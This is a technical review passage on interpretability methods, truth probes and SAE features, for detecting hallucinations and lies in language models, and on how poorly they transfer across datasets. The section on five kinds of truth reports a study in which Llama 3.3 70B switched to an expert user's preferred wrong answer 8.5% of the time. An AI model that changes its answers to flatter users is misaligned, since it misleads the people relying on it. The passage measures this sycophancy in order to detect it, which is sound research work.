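As a practical test, Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question and kept those that a probe classified as true. Accuracy rose from 55% to 64%. The probe kept 80% of the answers, so it removed about 35% of the wrong ones and 7% of the right ones. This filtering is useful, but most of the errors remained, and some of the improvement may come from detecting hard questions.

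### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The studies so far mostly vary the topic, wording or difficulty of factual statements. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth. Their FLEED dataset covers five:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Logical | 99 is less than 100 |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France |
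| Ethical | a verdict on whether a described action is wrong |
| Definitional | a triangle has three sides |

The ethical set has 4,000 items from an existing dataset. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the other four sets, with about 1,200 claims each, and the researchers filtered them by hand.

They also built two sets in which a reply's truth and its honesty can differ. For the *sycophancy* set, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a profile of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the reply a lie. In the honest replies, the user preferred the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe could not tell lies from honest replies by detecting agreement. Llama 3.3 70B, the main model, switched 8.5% of the time.

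The *expectation-inverted* set places True-False statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies because the user now expects false ones.

Probes trained and tested on the same set had AUROCs above 0.95. The results across sets were mixed:

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | empirical | 0.99 |
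| Any of the five kinds | sycophancy or expectation-inverted | about 0.55 |
| Sycophancy | definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted | the five kinds | about 0.28 |
| All sets together | each set | about as high as the best single-set probe |

The high scores among the five kinds may be slightly inflated, because Gemini sometimes made false claims by adding "not" or "no" to true ones. Negation that appears mainly in false claims can reveal the label. If a third of the false claims contained such a word and none of the true ones did, detecting the word would give an AUROC of 0.67 on every set. Negation alone would not explain a score of 0.99, but it would help a probe carry over from one kind to another.

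The expectation-inverted result is weak evidence about whether a general truth direction exists. Because the labels are reversed, a perfect detector of factual truth would have an AUROC near 0, while a detector of what the user expects would have one near 1. The probes' AUROCs were close to neither, so the instruction to be dishonest must have changed the activations the probes use.

The sycophancy result is harder to explain away because Ying and colleagues repeated the test using only questions that the model had first answered correctly. Switching answers then always produced a wrong one, so a detector of factual errors should have worked, but the probes still failed. However, the questions are harder than most FLEED claims, and Poulis and colleagues' results suggest that difficulty alone could weaken a probe.

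Chat training seems to be part of why truth probes carry over poorly to sycophancy. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth had AUROCs of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence for that link is correlational, and in the two Qwen models they tested, the shift appeared only when they constrained the probe's weights more strongly. The shift is another reason to test SAE features on the version of the model that will be used.

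### Measuring whether two probes agree

Researchers often compare two truth directions by their cosine, but this can mislead. The activations that Ying and colleagues studied have 8,192 entries but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes may differ greatly along directions where the activations hardly vary, and this has almost no effect on their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

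similarity = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

Suppose the first entry of the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83, which is right because most of the variation in both probes' scores comes from the first entry.

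Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is partly expected, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies that data almost perfectly, any probe with similar scores must also do well. Computing the weighted similarity also requires a probe trained on the test domain, and the labels used to train that probe could be used to measure transfer directly. The weighted similarity is more useful for checking claims about geometry. For example, Poulis and colleagues found that an instruction makes directions almost perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence of a change than the fall in AUROC.

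### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues argue that models have truth directions at every level of generality. To find general ones, they trained a probe on all the sets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% to 100% across the sets. After removing 21 directions shared by all or some of the sets, they trained probes on one set at a time. Many of these probes still worked well on their own set but did little better than chance on the others.

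In another test, they erased the information that predicted one kind of truth and retrained the probes. The retrained probes still worked on the kinds of truth they were trained on and on some others, but failed on the rest. This suggests that some directions work for several kinds of truth but not all.

To find out whether the model uses these directions, they steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions from SimpleQA Verified. They measured the change in

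log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer of the same type)

Directions specific to one set raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. An increase of 0.05 makes the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The gains were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, so steering mostly reinforced right answers rather than correcting wrong ones. The test used factual questions, which favours the specific directions because many of them came from sets of facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one.

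### One shared direction or several added together

Probes may fail to carry over because the model has no general truth direction, only separate ones for different kinds of statement, or because it has a general direction that probes miss when their training data are too narrow. The two-direction account of negation supports the second explanation, as does the success of probes trained on all of Ying and colleagues' datasets.

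That success is weaker evidence of a shared truth direction than it seems, because a probe can combine separate directions. Suppose true and false statements in one domain lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and those in another lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on the first domain scores every statement in the second as 0, so its AUROC there is 0.5. A probe along (1, 1) classifies both domains perfectly, although they share no truth direction. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility, which would explain why the general direction predicts truth but works poorly for steering the model.

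Leaving a domain out of training distinguishes the two readings. If a probe only adds up the directions it has seen, it should fail on a domain with its own direction, whereas a shared direction should carry over. Bürger and colleagues report 94% on unseen topics, and transfer from arithmetic to city statements reaches 0.96, so a shared direction better explains the results for simple factual claims in capable models. On sycophancy, probes trained on other kinds of truth come close to failing. Both readings could explain why probes succeed once sycophancy is added to the training data. A stronger test would train on every set except sycophancy, including the other kinds of lying.

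SAEs could provide further evidence on whether simple facts share a direction. If they do, the same feature might rank near the top for cities, animals and arithmetic, for both affirmative and negated statements. Ranking features by their worst score, as Ferrando and colleagues do, would find such a feature if it exists. Three of the four models Poulis and colleagues tested have public SAEs, at least for their base versions, so the experiment would take fairly little compute. Failing to find one would be harder to interpret, because an SAE can split one general direction into several features, each active on a narrower range of text.

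## How well hallucination detection carries over to new question sets

A hallucination detector trained on one question set may depend on the set's subject, the length of its answers, whether each question comes with a passage, or how often and why the model is wrong. It may then do worse on a set that differs in any of these ways. For example, the AUROC of Chen and colleagues' HalluSAE fell from 0.929 on HaluEval to 0.804 on TriviaQA. The evidence on such drops comes from direct tests of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and from linear probes.

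### The transfer table

The standard test is a table with one row for each training set and one column for each test set. It takes four steps:

1. Train a detector on each set, using only that set to choose the features, layer, token and cutoff.
2. Test it on held-out questions from the same set. This gives a ceiling for that column of the table.
3. Shuffle the training labels, retrain and test again, many times. This gives a floor.
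4. Apply the unchanged detector to every other set.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure, freezing even the scaling of the activations, and its shuffled-label scores stayed between 0.47 and 0.52. A single shuffle can mislead on a new set, because a probe with an arbitrary direction may score 0.3 or 0.7 if right and wrong answers happen to differ along that direction. The spread over many shuffles therefore matters as much as the average.

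In this invented example, each cell is an AUROC:

| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on passages | Tested on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Passages | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Five of the six transfers to a new question set score between 0.04 and 0.15 below the ceiling in their column. The sixth, the trivia detector tested on arithmetic, scores 0.62 below its ceiling and tends to rank correct answers as more likely to be errors than wrong ones. Because of this one result, the average drop of 0.17, from 0.87 on the diagonal to 0.70 on new sets, is larger than the drop in any of the other five transfers.

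Orgad and colleagues score each transfer by the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever is larger. This detects a signal even if it is reversed, but it would turn the AUROC of 0.30 into 0.70 and hide the failure. Someone applying the detector to new questions without labels would not know to reverse its scores.

A shift in the scores can also go unnoticed if only the AUROC is reported. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff flags 10% of them. If every score is one point higher on the new set, the AUROC stays the same, but the old cutoff now flags 39% of correct answers. A table of transfer results should therefore come with a second table giving the false alarm rate at the original cutoff.

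### SAE features for unanswerable questions

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested how well single SAE features carry over to new question sets in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* They looked for features that indicate *answerability*, meaning whether the model has what it needs to answer a question. A model that answers an unanswerable question has to guess or invent something, so such a feature could be used to predict hallucinations. However, the labels describe the question rather than the model's response, and a model may correctly decline to answer an unanswerable question.

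| Question set | Questions tested | What makes a question unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,800 | the passage does not contain the answer |
| IDK | 484 | a very short passage omits a detail, such as where an arrest took place |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | a yes/no question comes with the passage from a similar question |
| Equations | 2,000 | one variable has no given value |
| Celebrities | 600 | the question asks the age of a person with a randomly generated name, not a popular actor |

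They used the chat version of Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31. On 2,000 further SQuAD questions, half of them answerable, they recorded every feature's value at the last token and found the features that best predicted the label. They fitted a scale and a cutoff for each of the best features, then used the same scales and cutoffs on the other sets. The main tests used each feature's raw score before the activation threshold, which made more useful features available. For comparison, they trained linear probes on ten different samples of the training data.

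At layer 31, the best features classified about 80% of new SQuAD questions correctly, and the linear probes about 90%. On the other sets, neither was consistently better. Several features and the probe did well on equations. A few features matched the probe on IDK, and a few did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ. Results at layer 20 were generally worse. The probes' accuracy on new sets varied widely between training samples, even though their directions were very similar. Rewording the prompt in five ways made little difference on SQuAD, so small changes in the instruction don't explain the failures.

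Good features for the other sets did exist, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each set separately, they found a feature with an accuracy above 80% for each one. Luck can't explain this, because by the formula given earlier, the best of 131,072 useless features would have an AUROC of only about 0.62 on a balanced set the size of IDK, the smallest of the five.

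The best SAE feature for each question set may detect something specific to that set, such as famous actors in the celebrity set or an undefined symbol in the equation set, so these features don't establish that the SAE contains a general feature for answerability. A single feature that works on all five sets would be evidence for a general feature. Ranking features by their worst score across sets, as Ferrando and colleagues did for names, could find it, but this requires labelled questions from several sets.

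Heindrich and colleagues also combined features into groups of up to five, at each step trying the 50 best groups with each of the 500 best single features. Larger groups did better on SQuAD, but on the other sets they did no better than the best single feature. Running the search on BoolQ instead of SQuAD could make the results much worse. All of BoolQ's unanswerable questions come from mismatched pairs of questions and passages, so a feature can do well there just by detecting mismatches.

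These results are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, they are accuracies at a cutoff fitted on the training set, so a feature that still ranks new questions correctly can look useless if its scores have shifted. Second, Heindrich and colleagues could identify the features that did well on new sets only because they had labels for those sets, so someone with labels for SQuAD alone could not have picked them.

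*Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, found a similar pattern. Its SAE features were very good at separating the questions used to find them, but mainly detected contradictions between the image, the question and the answer options. Features found on flawed maths problems carried over to other maths problems but did not work on MuSiQue, where recognising that a question has no answer requires combining several facts.

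### Error detectors across ten tasks

Orgad and colleagues tested detectors of a model's own errors on ten datasets, including trivia, common-sense puzzles, arithmetic and the sentiment of film reviews. They applied linear probes to the exact answer tokens in the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each test set, they chose the layer and token that worked best on that same set, which gave the transferred probes a small advantage.

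Probes scored above 0.5 in most transfers to new datasets, but they rarely beat a simple, training-free detector based on the lowest raw score the model gave to any token in its answer. A probe could score above 0.5 on a new dataset just by picking up the confidence already visible in the model's output. The probes beat the simple detector most clearly when moved between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, which all require recalling facts.

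Orgad and colleagues also studied the kinds of error within TriviaQA. They sampled 30 answers to each question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern from the activations behind a single answer:

| Pattern over 30 answers | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| The model declines at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| It is right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
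| It repeats the same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| A right and a wrong answer are about equally common | 0.61–0.68 |
| It gives more than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

The activations clearly show when the model's answers vary from sample to sample, but are much less informative when it keeps repeating the same mistake. A lower AUROC on a new question set may therefore mean that the set produces more misconceptions, which the model repeats, and fewer guesses, which vary. Sampling several answers per question and reporting a separate AUROC for each kind of error would show whether this is the case.

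### Directions that differ between tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained linear probes on three small models' answers to seven question sets (*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, 2025). In their main results, for Qwen 2.5 7B, probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA, which all mostly test factual recall, also worked on the other two. Probes trained on biology questions or arithmetic problems generally did not carry over to other sets.

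Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which the paper overstates by calling them near-orthogonal. The model's activations have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in a space that large would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even 0.3 is a substantial overlap. The cosine also explained only 35% of the variation in how much the AUROC fell. Ying and colleagues showed that an ordinary cosine can be a poor guide to whether two probes give similar scores.

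*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, reports stronger separation between the directions for different question sets. The directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA had cosine similarities below 0.15 in two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but partly overlapped in Gemma 2 2B.

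Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, in which most weights are zero. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared fewer than 15% of the entries they used, but the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30%. If several entries carry the same information, a sparse probe may keep any one of them, so two probes for the same task could also differ. Comparing probes trained on two halves of one set would show how much they differ. Kamiński and colleagues did this for ordinary directions, which were 14 to 29 degrees apart.

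Azizian and colleagues found better evidence that the tasks differ by testing this more directly. They trained a probe on six sets and tested it on the seventh, where it did much worse than a probe trained on that set. The best weighted sum of the six sets' separate probes also did worse than the seventh set's own probe. The direction for the seventh task must therefore contain something that the other six lack. A more flexible detector, with a gate that chose among 16 small neural networks, did no better than a single linear probe.

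### A shortcut in RAGTruth

A detector may also fail on a new set because it was not really detecting hallucinations on the old one. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found an example in RAGTruth. Models hallucinate far more often on one of its three tasks, writing a description from a table of data. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were:

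| | Question answering | Text from data tables | Summaries | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with hallucinations | 52% | 86% | 46% | – |
| AUROC of ReDeEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| AUROC of flagging every data-table answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

ReDeEP, a leading detector at the time, scored higher on the combined data than on any single task. Most of its overall score could come from recognising the task. This is easy because the data-table prompts contain JSON, a structured data format, and a linear probe on the activations identified these prompts with an AUROC of 1.0. Reporting each task separately avoids this problem. RAGLens did well within each task on the same model's answers, so this shortcut alone can't explain its results.

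Dubanowska and colleagues then trained several detectors on one task or dataset and tested them on another. One was a classifier that used 4,096 SAE features from Llama 2 7B. Within single tasks, it did about as well as logistic regression on the raw activations. Across tasks and datasets, nearly all the detectors scored close to 0.5, and the researchers concluded that none of them works outside its training data.

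For the SAE classifier, this conclusion goes too far. In five of its six tests across RAGTruth tasks, the reported AUROC is exactly 0.5000 and the classifier flagged every answer as a hallucination. Varied scores would almost never give exactly 0.5000. The figures fit a different measure, the average of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of correct answers passed at one cutoff. For question answering, the published precision and recall fit a test in which the classifier caught 41 of 52 hallucinations and passed 61 of 98 correct answers:

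(41/52 + 61/98) / 2 ≈ 0.7055

This equals the reported AUROC. The cutoff clearly failed on the new tasks, but the classifier's scores might still have ranked the answers correctly.

The results for Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA don't have this problem and support the pessimistic reading. SAPLMA's AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.65 across the RAGTruth tasks, and between 0.44 and 0.56 when Dubanowska and colleagues trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on answers to SQuAD questions.

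### When only the cutoff fails

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, measured the effect of the cutoff directly. They looked for a direction that marks unanswerable questions in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using four question sets in which a passage may or may not contain the answer. At each layer, and at several tokens after the question, they subtracted the average activation for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. They then added each difference to the activations while the model ran, and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable", rather than the one that best classified the training questions.

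The direction caught 82% to 84% of unanswerable questions on the set used to find it, slightly fewer than the 86% to 87% that a logistic regression caught. On new sets, the logistic regression's rate dropped by an average of 30.2%, and the direction's by 7.4%. A detector can always catch more unanswerable questions by flagging more questions overall, so the comparison should also account for false alarms, as the F1 score does. The direction's F1 score was 1.8 to 11.9 points higher than the logistic regression's on three of the four sets, and 8.4 to 12.2 points lower on MuSiQue.

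The direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions on every set, but the best cutoff varied. Lavi and colleagues got better results when they kept the direction and reset the cutoff using labelled questions from the new set. Researchers could easily choose SAE features by steering in the same way, although in earlier experiments the features that best detected unfamiliar names often had little effect on refusals.

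Resetting the cutoff takes labels from the new set. Azizian and colleagues tried to set a safe cutoff without them. They wanted their detector to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task, and compared the default cutoff with two forms of conformal prediction:

| Cutoff | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
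| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

With the standard method, the average share of wrong answers accepted met the target, but in a fifth of the tests the detector accepted at least 47% of them. The stricter method met the target much more reliably but rejected three quarters of the correct answers. A new cutoff can correct for shifted scores, but not for a detector's poor ranking of the new answers.

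### New combinations of familiar concepts

A detector may also fail when the new data contains only familiar concepts but combines some of them for the first time. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that this follows from superposition.

Suppose a model has only two entries for three concepts. An invented detail has the direction (1, 0), a date has (0, 1) and a citation has (−0.8, −0.6). In the training data, invented details appear only with dates, and citations appear only in accurate answers. A probe based on the difference between the two averages computes 3x + y, with a cutoff of 1:

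| Answer | Activation | Probe score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detail and date, in training | (1, 1) | 4 | hallucination |
| Date and citation, in training | (−0.8, 0.4) | −2 | accurate |
| Invented detail and citation, new | (0.2, −0.6) | 0 | accurate (wrong) |

The probe makes no mistakes on the training data but misses the new combination. An SAE feature for invented details with encoder weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5 would miss it too, because its raw score is 0.2. The activation still contains enough information to identify the invented detail. If at most two concepts are active and their strengths can't be negative, only an invented detail plus a citation can produce (0.2, −0.6). A method that searches for the right combination of concepts for each input would find it, but an SAE applies the same encoder formula to every input.

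Barin-Pacela and colleagues used artificial data with 50 to 10,000 known concepts to test classification on combinations of concepts left out of training. A search method given the true concept directions classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, regardless of the number of concepts. When it learned the directions from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it did worse than the probe with many more concepts. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations.

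The main fault was in the directions the SAEs had learned. Neither replacing the encoder with the search method, while keeping those directions, nor adding training data improved the results much. This is one possible explanation for the erratic transfer in Heindrich and colleagues' experiments. They suspect the training objective and the tendency of SAEs to split a complex concept into several features.

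So far there is little evidence that this explains failures in real models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the search method averaged 95.8%, a linear probe 95.6% and an SAE 94.6%, but these tests did not leave any combinations out of the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark does so for natural text. A hallucination dataset could do this by leaving out invented citations while including accurate citations and other kinds of invented detail.

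### Better results, and how different the new sets were

Several studies report more successful transfers. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used TriviaQA to train a detector based on how activations change when the input is slightly altered. Without any adjustment, the detector had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral on DROP, a reading-comprehension set, and 0.71 to 0.73 for Qwen. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) trained sparse probes on three question sets, and all six transfers between them were better than chance. A probe trained on biomedical questions had an AUROC of 0.65 on general ones, compared with 0.70 for a probe trained on the general questions. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports losses of 5 to 16 percentage points when probes trained on TriviaQA were tested on PopQA and on a set of conversations. Obeso and colleagues'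 probes, trained on long answers, also lost little performance when tested on short ones.

How encouraging such results are depends on what the two sets share. Kamiński and colleagues tested how well probes carry over, using six models and six sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions had one of three flaws, with two sets for each: a maths problem omits a quantity, a passage omits the answer, or nobody knows the answer. Probes carried over well between sets with the same flaw, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 for maths and 0.77 to 0.90 for passages. A classifier that used only word frequencies did far worse on these sets, so the probes were not just detecting vocabulary.

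Word frequencies alone separated questions that nobody can answer from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.94 on each set, and a word classifier trained on one set scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. In both sets, the answerable questions came from ordinary factual quizzes, while the unanswerable ones came from a separate source. A probe that carries over between these two sets may therefore be detecting only the style of the questions.

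Transfer between questions that are unanswerable for different reasons depended heavily on the layer. Between maths and SQuAD, AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 at the layers first chosen. Adding two more question sets changed the chosen layer in three models, and the range widened to 0.38 to 0.94. Kamiński and colleagues therefore leave open whether models represent these kinds of unanswerability separately.

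An artefact in the test set can also make transfer look better than it is. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval, where they scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. For three of the four models, the question-answering score was higher than the score on RAGTruth. But length alone separates most of HaluEval's prepared wrong answers from the right ones, and a probe could learn to use length while training on RAGTruth.

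In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that artefacts explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They compared 22 detectors on six datasets. For four of the datasets, their prompts included the reference answer, and some detectors scored nearly 1. On RAGTruth, all 22 scored between 0.43 and 0.57, although two supervised probes reached 0.91 on another dataset of freely written answers.

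The RAGTruth result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the test set was small. The test used only 500 of RAGTruth's nearly 18,000 answers and scored the detector on a fifth of those, about 31 in one class and 69 in the other. On a sample that size, a useless detector could score anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.62 by chance, and a moderately good one could easily fall in the same range. RAGLens, trained on far more of the data, did much better.

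### Training on several question sets

Training on a mixture of question sets can improve performance on new ones, and it works best when the mixture resembles the test data. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to predict how likely a model is to answer a question correctly. Probes trained on both trivia and arithmetic generally gave the most accurate probabilities on those sets and on related ones, such as SimpleQA and harder maths problems. On MMLU and GPQA, two sets of exam questions, probes trained on a single set were sometimes better.

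*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding code to maths training data greatly improved detection in code without harming detection in maths. Because the training data then included code, this does not show that the detector would work on a third kind of task. Azizian and colleagues' probes, trained on six sets, still did badly on the seventh. Mixing training sets seems to help mainly by covering more of the questions a detector will be used on, so the mixture should include the kinds that users will ask.

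Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, looked for a signal that behaves the same way in every domain. They continued the conversation for several turns after the model's first answer and measured how sharply the model's uncertainty fluctuated. It fluctuated more when the first answer was a hallucination, and a detector based on these fluctuations carried over to new domains better than the other detectors they compared it with. The extra turns make this detector slower than reading a feature or a probe once.

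A detector that works on new question sets may still be less useful than a simple prompt. Kamiński and colleagues used probes trained on other kinds of question to decide when a model should decline to answer. The probes worked better than no intervention, but a one-line prompt telling the model to abstain worked better than the probes.
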